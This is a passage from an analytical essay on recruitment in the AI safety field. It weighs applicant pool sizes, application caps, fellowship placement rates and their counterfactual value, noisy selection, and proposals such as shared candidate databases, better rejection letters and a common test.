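The value of that extra third of a standard deviation depends on how much people differ in what they produce. In an ordinary office job, one standard deviation might be worth 25% of the average applicant's output. In research, a few people may produce many times more than everyone else. The next table includes cases in which each extra standard deviation of ability doubles or triples a person's output. The best of 1,000 applicants produces nine or ten times as much as a typical one if output doubles, and more than 30 times as much if it triples.

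The table shows the hired person's expected output, again with a validity of 0.5, on a scale where the average applicant produces 1. The last column gives the extra output over three years, in years of an average applicant's work.

| Effect of one standard deviation of ability | Hired from 100 | Hired from 1,000 | Extra output over three years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 25% of average output | 1.3 | 1.4 | 0.3 years |
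| Doubles output | 2.3 | 2.9 | 1.9 years |
| Triples output | 3.5 | 5.2 | 5.1 years |

If each of the 900 extra applicants spends four hours on the form, together they spend 3,600 hours, or about two years of full-time work. For an ordinary office job, that time is worth far more than the extra output. If ability doubles output, the gain is worth roughly as much as the applicants' time, and if it triples output, the larger pool is clearly worthwhile.

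The employer spends 75 hours reading 900 more applications at five minutes each, and it gets all the extra output, so it will usually want the larger pool even when the field as a whole would be better off with fewer applications.

*Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* doubts that the best candidate for a job in communications or fundraising is five or ten times better than the next. This doubt seems right for most such jobs, so the large applicant pools they attract probably waste a lot of time. Large pools are easier to justify for research and leadership jobs, but only if the employer can recognise exceptional people.

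These figures also rest on the optimistic assumption that the extra applicants are as good as the first 100. Munis reports that the number of applicants per job has doubled since spring 2022 across the wider job market. The Argument, an American magazine, cites a New York Times report that applications on LinkedIn rose 45% in a year. Much of this growth could come from the same people applying for more jobs with less care. A rising number of applicants is therefore weak evidence of a surplus, and it helps employers less than the table suggests.

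### Should employers cap applications?

One proposal in the February debate was that employers stop accepting applications after a set number, such as 70. If 700 people would otherwise have applied, the expected ability of the person hired drops from about 1.6 to 1.2 standard deviations above average. If each application takes four hours, the 630 people who no longer apply save 2,520 hours in total.

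A cap on applications does more damage when the job requires a rare combination of skills. If one applicant in 300 is suitable, a pool of 700 has a 90% chance of including at least one, while a pool of 70 has only a 21% chance. Capping makes more sense for a junior research post, where dozens of people could do the work, than for a head of operations who must already know AI safety.

Taking the first 70 would also favour people who see the advertisement early, and automated applications would probably arrive before careful ones. Parents and people with demanding jobs would be more likely to miss out. An employer could avoid this by accepting applications for a week and drawing 70 at random.

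Limiting how many people reach the longer stages would lose fewer good people. Suppose 700 applicants each spend 15 minutes on a short form, and the employer invites the 70 most promising to spend four hours on a full application. Together they spend 455 hours, instead of the 2,800 it would take for all 700 to complete the full application, and the employer can still look for a rare profile among all 700. The participant who complained about wasted time pointed out that simpler applications would encourage more people to apply. But even if the number of applicants doubled to 1,400, the total would be 630 hours if the employer still invited 70.

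### What should employers and career advisers tell applicants?

A commenter in the February debate compared the field's recruitment to a vegan restaurant that advertises its tacos all over the city and runs out after 50 customers. The tacos may be as good as promised, but people who crossed town for nothing will think the restaurant is badly run and may not come back. The commenter wanted the restaurant to keep advertising but to say that it only had tacos for the first 50 customers. Someone else objected that a long queue often attracts people to a restaurant.

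Another participant had small children, a demanding job and no degree from a top college. This person didn't object if employers could fill every post with recent graduates of elite colleges, but wanted to be told if that was the case, because applying would be pointless.

In 2025, Barnes wrote that even if the effective altruism movement wasn't short of talent, the problems it worked on were. This distinction is reasonable and directs people towards jobs in government or companies that they might not have considered. But someone deciding whether to leave a job needs to know how many posts exist, and people who hear "the world needs more people working on this" as a promise of work have some reason to feel misled.

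Discouraging messages can also deter suitable applicants. An 80,000 Hours staff member who had run five hiring rounds said that some people underestimate how well they would fit a job, and that women and people from ethnic minorities are more likely to rule themselves out. The staff member was often most excited by candidates with good judgement and organisation, who might not think they matched a list of specific requirements. They also doubted that all 715 jobs then on the board each attracted hundreds of applicants from the movement, though they had no figures on which jobs got few applicants.

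80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that organisations publish how many people apply for each job they fill. A commenter replied that this ratio is a poor measure of how good an applicant has to be, giving the example of Walmart, which accepted only about 2.6% of applicants in Washington. Publishing the median applicant's experience would not help either. If the median is less than a year but the best ten applicants each have more than 15 years, the median is irrelevant to a beginner's chances.

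Even a rough ratio of applicants to offers would help people decide how much time to spend on an application. One commenter on *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* proposed multiplying the chance of an offer by what the offer is worth to the applicant. If an offer is worth $20,000 and the chance is 1%, the application is worth $200, or ten hours for someone who values their time at $20 an hour. On the same assumptions, the special-projects job that drew 670 applications would be worth only about an hour and a half of an average applicant's time. Someone with exactly the right background should spend longer, but they need to know what that background is.

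Employers could publish how many applicants they thought could have done the job, and what the others most often lacked. If 20 people could have done it, rejected applicants would know that the employer had been choosy. If nobody could, that would be evidence of a real shortage, and readers would know which skills to learn.

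## What has been tried, and what do the results say about the cause?

If employers reject good people because they can't tell who is good, then watching applicants work for a few months should lead to many hires. Fellowships do this on the largest scale. Anthropic reports that over 35% of the fellows in its past cohorts later joined it full-time to work on AI safety. Its programme lasts four months and doesn't require a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning. Even if half of its more than 200 fellows haven't finished yet, that rate means more than 35 hires. A higher figure of over 40% has circulated for the first cohort, but Anthropic planned that cohort for only 10 to 15 people, so it would mean about five to seven hires.

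Most other programmes count alumni who work anywhere in the field. For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up more than 600 people from nine fellowships. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026) reviews what 17 programmes publish about their results. *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* covers 36 fellows who stayed on after the main programme.

| Programme | Result | What it counts | Figure from |
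| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, past cohorts | over 35% | Working full-time on AI safety at Anthropic | Anthropic |
| MATS, before 2025 | 80% | Went on to work on AI safety | *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* |
| MATS, 2024 extension | 61% | Working full-time on AI safety within five months | *MATS Spring 2024 extension retrospective* |
| Nine fellowships together | around 80% | Still working in AI safety | Clay |
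| LASR Labs | 90% | Went on to work in AI safety or security | Thomas-Walters |
| BlueDot | 25% | In "impactful roles" within six months | Thomas-Walters |
| Kairos | about 80 people | In full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations | Kairos |

These figures are hard to compare. BlueDot doesn't define an impactful role, and LASR Labs gives its 90% only in recruitment posts. Working on AI safety also doesn't always mean having a job. A third of the fellows in the 2024 extension were doing independent research, which often depends on grants. More than 10% of the people in Clay's data did another fellowship afterwards, which suggests that one fellowship wasn't always enough to get hired.

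### Would these people have found jobs anyway?

None of the 17 programmes has published a comparison between its fellows and similar people who didn't take part. Without one, a high placement rate may only show that a programme picked people who would have succeeded anyway.

Suppose 80 of 100 fellows later work in AI safety, but 60 of them would have done so without the fellowship. The programme has changed the careers of 20 people. If employers would otherwise have filled 15 of those 20 posts with someone equally good, the field has gained only five workers, but if all 20 posts would have stayed empty, it has gained 20. The published placement rate would be 80% in both cases.

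In *MATS alumni impact analysis* (2024), 78% of those who replied thought it possible or probable that, without the programme, they would not have produced their publication. Only 46% of alumni answered, and people who enjoyed a programme may overestimate what it did for them. Thomas-Walters also points out that 30% would have taken part without a stipend, and suggests that people that motivated would probably have entered the field anyway. Some might not have, though, since one experienced professional in the 2026 interviews offered to work unpaid and still struggled to get in.

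Ryan Kidd of MATS replied to Thomas-Walters that the programme mainly aims to get people into the field sooner. In the same survey, 10% of alumni said MATS had brought their publication forward by more than six months, and another 14% by one to six months. Kidd also quoted the founder of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests AI models for deception, as saying that Apollo would not exist without MATS. If that is right, MATS has created jobs as well as helping people to fill them.

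Nobody seems to have asked employers whom they would have hired instead. The closest evidence comes from 80,000 Hours, which counted 15 placements where it had suggested someone the employer was not otherwise considering. This supports the search-friction explanation, because these employers hired people they had not found themselves. It doesn't show how good the next candidate would have been.

In a later MATS survey, from 2025, 32 of 123 respondents said the fellowship helped them through better research or technical skills, 30 through a stronger CV, 24 through professional contacts and 21 through a mentor's reference. A stronger CV or a reference helps employers see a researcher's ability but doesn't improve it. The answers therefore fit both the explanation that employers struggle to judge newcomers and the explanation that newcomers need training. MATS warns that successful alumni were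 more likely to respond.

### Do rejected applicants later do well?

No AI safety programme seems to have published a study of what its rejected applicants did next. Such a study would be the most direct evidence on whether programmes reject good people. ML4Good, which runs short training courses and was not among the 17 programmes, released an assessment of its own results after reading Thomas-Walters's audit. It said it would aim to add a comparison group for its next cohort.

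MATS reports that mentors ranked 188 applicants in summer 2026 who said whether they had applied before, and 86 of them (46%) had. Most of those 86 had presumably been rejected. Among experimental-track applicants whose applications reached mentors, the mentors considered 26% of returning applicants and 15% of first-time applicants good enough to rank. Many rejected applicants are therefore worth considering again a year or two later, though some may have improved in the meantime.

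Neel Nanda, who leads a research team at Google DeepMind, chooses MATS fellows through a separate process. Applicants spend about 12 hours on a research problem, and the best then do several weeks of online training. MATS's *A4 — Did the special-advance pathways add value?* looked at 23 of Nanda's trainees who also went through the main selection in summer 2026. Mentors ranked eight of the 14 whose composite scores were too low to pass and five of the nine who passed, almost the same proportion.

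So among people who had already done well in a long test, the composite score seemed to add nothing. But the groups are tiny, and Nanda may have ranked some of them himself. MATS concluded that the composite scores for these people were correct by their own criteria and that Nanda was looking for something else. Only these people's later work could show which method was better.

First impressions of junior researchers can also be wrong. Thomas-Walters cites data the researcher Lawrence Chan collected from one senior researcher, who had rated the promise of 60 juniors and later rated them again. The average rating barely changed, but individual ratings typically moved up or down by 1.4 points out of ten. The two juniors who did best had first seemed "somewhat above average" and "below average".

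Chan also describes individual cases in *Evaluations (of new AI Safety researchers) can be noisy*. OpenAI twice rejected Chan for an internship without an interview. Beth Barnes, who later founded METR, never reached an interview for an internship at a large technology company. She also thought she had probably scored below the usual admission threshold on a programming bootcamp's test, but at the bootcamp she found she was not much slower than people known for being good at coding. *Thoughts on interviewing candidates for AI safety* reports that its writer was rejected by several fellowships, got into MATS, and then gave one of the featured talks at the end of the programme.

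These cases show that selection makes mistakes, but not how often. They come from people who wrote about doing well in the field after a rejection, so they leave out people who gave up and people who were correctly rejected.

### How to measure what selection misses

Thomas-Walters proposes comparing applicants just above a programme's cutoff with those just below it. The two groups should be almost equally good, so a large difference in their later careers would probably come from the programme. If many of those just below the cutoff entered the field anyway and did well, the programme would have turned away capable people.

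The study would not need a survey, because jobs and publications are usually public. Kairos has already used an AI agent to find past participants in its own programmes who now work in AI safety, and staff checked each result. A programme could run the same search on rejected applicants if it had their consent or another legal basis for using their data.

Small sample sizes are a bigger obstacle. Like the comparison of insiders and outsiders, the study would need about 80 people in each group to reliably detect a gap of 20 percentage points, and nearly 300 in each to detect a gap of ten. Even MATS, with its waiting list of 63, would have to combine several cohorts, and smaller programmes would have to pool their data.

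Some commenters wanted MATS to run a stronger test by admitting people at random from among its best applicants. Kidd objected that mentors are unpaid volunteers who choose their own fellows, that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and that the results would take 6 to 18 months. These are good reasons not to randomise, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants.

Someone who works with ML4Good raised a different objection, that its courses exist mainly for the best three of about 15 participants, and a study of people near the cutoff would miss them. Thomas-Walters answered that those participants are also the most likely to succeed without help. People near the cutoff are the right ones to study to find out whether the field wastes good applicants.

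### A residency for generalists

If generalists are scarce because they have no way into the field, a programme for them should produce people employers want to hire. Kairos and Constellation, which runs a shared office and several programmes in Berkeley, started the Generator Residency to give generalists a way in. Their announcement, *AI safety's biggest talent gap isn't researchers* (2026), argues that able juniors who could learn to be programme managers, chiefs of staff or founders become researchers instead, even when research doesn't suit them, because research fellowships give them experience and a credential that employers recognise.

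The first 27 residents spent three months in Berkeley in summer 2026. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer* describes their projects, but there seem to be no figures yet on how many got jobs. Kairos calls the cohort successful without giving a measure of success.

Some residents did the kind of work that employers say they can't find people for. One was chief of staff to the founder of a new organisation and worked mostly on recruitment. Another assisted a team leader at Constellation, and a third worked on recruitment and strategy at METR. An employer can learn a lot about a generalist in three months, so job offers from these hosts would be good evidence that generalists had lacked a chance to prove themselves. But more than half of the residents worked on recruitment, training or other field-building, so the cohort is a weaker test of demand for generalists outside field-building.

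Kairos grew from three staff in January 2026 to 12 by the time it announced its new grant, and it hoped to have 18 by the end of the year. Most of its jobs are for generalists. It could hardly have grown so fast if suitable generalists were almost impossible to find, although it trains hundreds of people and so knows the candidates unusually well.

### More managers and experienced entrants

Several new programmes address the shortage of supervisors and senior staff. One Generator resident interviewed more than ten managers in AI safety, found that new managers typically get no training, and began a series of workshops for them. If a lack of supervision limits hiring, managers who take part should be able to supervise more juniors, and their organisations should then hire more. It is too early to tell whether this is happening.

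Other residents organised the Lateral Workshop, a three-day event in September 2026 for experienced professionals considering a move into the field. Constellation's *Advancing AI safety collaboration, talent, and insight* describes a salaried year in which experienced people work on projects of their choice. MATS added a track for founders and field-builders to its autumn 2026 programme, which ended on 4 December. None of the three has published results. If many workshop participants find jobs soon afterwards, that would suggest experienced outsiders lack only contacts and some context, rather than judgement that takes years to develop.

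MATS has hired research managers from other industries. According to MATS, one spent seven years as a data analyst for a baseball team, and another spent 12 years as a user-experience researcher at Google. The analyst had first taken BlueDot courses and joined AI Safety Camp, a part-time research programme. So at least one employer fills a supposedly scarce role with people from outside the field, though it has not published how they compare with managers from inside it.

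Training juniors may also take less time than employers fear. Kairos used to think the most promising people in its programmes needed one to three years to make a real contribution, but it now estimates five to nine months. It attributes the change mainly to people feeling more urgency and, for example, leaving university or a well-paid job to start sooner. The estimate covers only the best participants, roughly the top tenth at SPAR, so it supports taking a chance on outstanding juniors more than on typical ones.

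### Passing on what employers learn

The table shows how far efforts to reuse information about near misses and fellows had got by late 2026.

| Measure | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Referring strong candidates to other employers case by case | In use |
| Sharing coding scores and references between MATS and Astra | In use |
| Rejection letters that direct people to suitable programmes | In use at some organisations |
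| Talent Commons, a shared database of applicants and fellows | Being tested |
| One application for several research programmes | Planned by Kairos |
| Letting near misses skip the first round elsewhere | Proposed |
| A standard evaluation from each fellow's mentor, for employers to use | Proposed |
| Four-week trials for hiring | Proposed |

Kairos is testing Talent Commons, a shared database of candidates, with MATS and Constellation. Organisations add information about people who have agreed to share it, and employers can search all of it. At present, organisations exchange spreadsheets in a dozen different formats. Candidates can see their full profiles and leave at any time. The database could help show whether the right people are scarce or just hard to find. If employers use it to fill posts that had been open for months, the right people existed. If they search it and still can't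 find a head of operations, the shortage is probably real.

Sharing judgements can lower a good applicant's chance of getting in anywhere, though. Suppose the applicant has a 30% chance of acceptance at each of two programmes. If the programmes judge independently, the chance of getting into at least one is 51%. If the second programme relies on the first one's score, the chance stays at 30%. A database used mainly to recommend near misses would avoid much of this, because a rejection elsewhere would not count against anyone.

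The four marks that MATS collects from mentors mostly reflect one overall impression, so an employer might learn from a standard form how good a mentor thinks someone is, but not reliably whether that person is better at choosing problems or carrying out experiments. Mentors would also have a reason to be generous once a fellow's job depended on the form.

Nanda's process is a working example of a short trial. In one recent round, Nanda planned to admit about 32 people to a paid, five-week online phase ending with a two-week project in pairs, then choose about eight of them for 12 weeks of closer supervision. Participants mostly direct their own work, so the trial probably takes less senior time per person than the ones Open Philanthropy ran in 2018. In the summer 2025 cohort, five people who did not reach the final phase found other MATS mentors because they had taken part. This is some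 of the best evidence that assessing unproven people for longer can identify some whom other mentors want.

Better rejection letters are much cheaper. ML4Good has seven versions of its rejection letter, including ones for applicants who nearly got in, those who chose the wrong track, and overqualified applicants, whom it invites to teach. *AI fellowship rejection letter templates and lessons* offers two free templates, which its author wrote for a fellowship in Lisbon after collecting letters from 26 organisations. A good letter may keep a promising person in the field, but there seems to be no evidence on how many people follow the advice in these letters or what happens to them.

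### One test for many employers

One of the 2026 interviewees suggested learning from the US government's former Presidential Management Fellows programme. Graduates in any subject took a single national assessment, which tested whether they could write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and communicate well. The interviewee said that every federal agency recognised a pass. Successful candidates then had two paid years in which they and the government could find out whether they suited each other.

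A similar test for AI safety would save applicants time. If 1,000 people each send eight applications that take four hours apiece, they spend 32,000 hours in total, while a common six-hour test would take them 6,000. It would also help experienced professionals who don't know which of their achievements AI safety employers will recognise.

But all those agencies belonged to one government. AI safety employers are independent, and nobody can make them accept a shared result. They also look for different skills. MATS found that mentors who study the inner workings of AI models put more weight on mathematics and research skill, while those who work on controlling AI systems put more weight on software engineering and soft skills. With only one test, an applicant who had a bad day would also lose every opportunity at once.

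A common test would also not add any jobs, so many junior researchers would pass it and still compete for the same few positions. It would be more useful in operations and management, where employers have trouble judging experience from other industries, provided they were willing to teach new hires the AI safety context.
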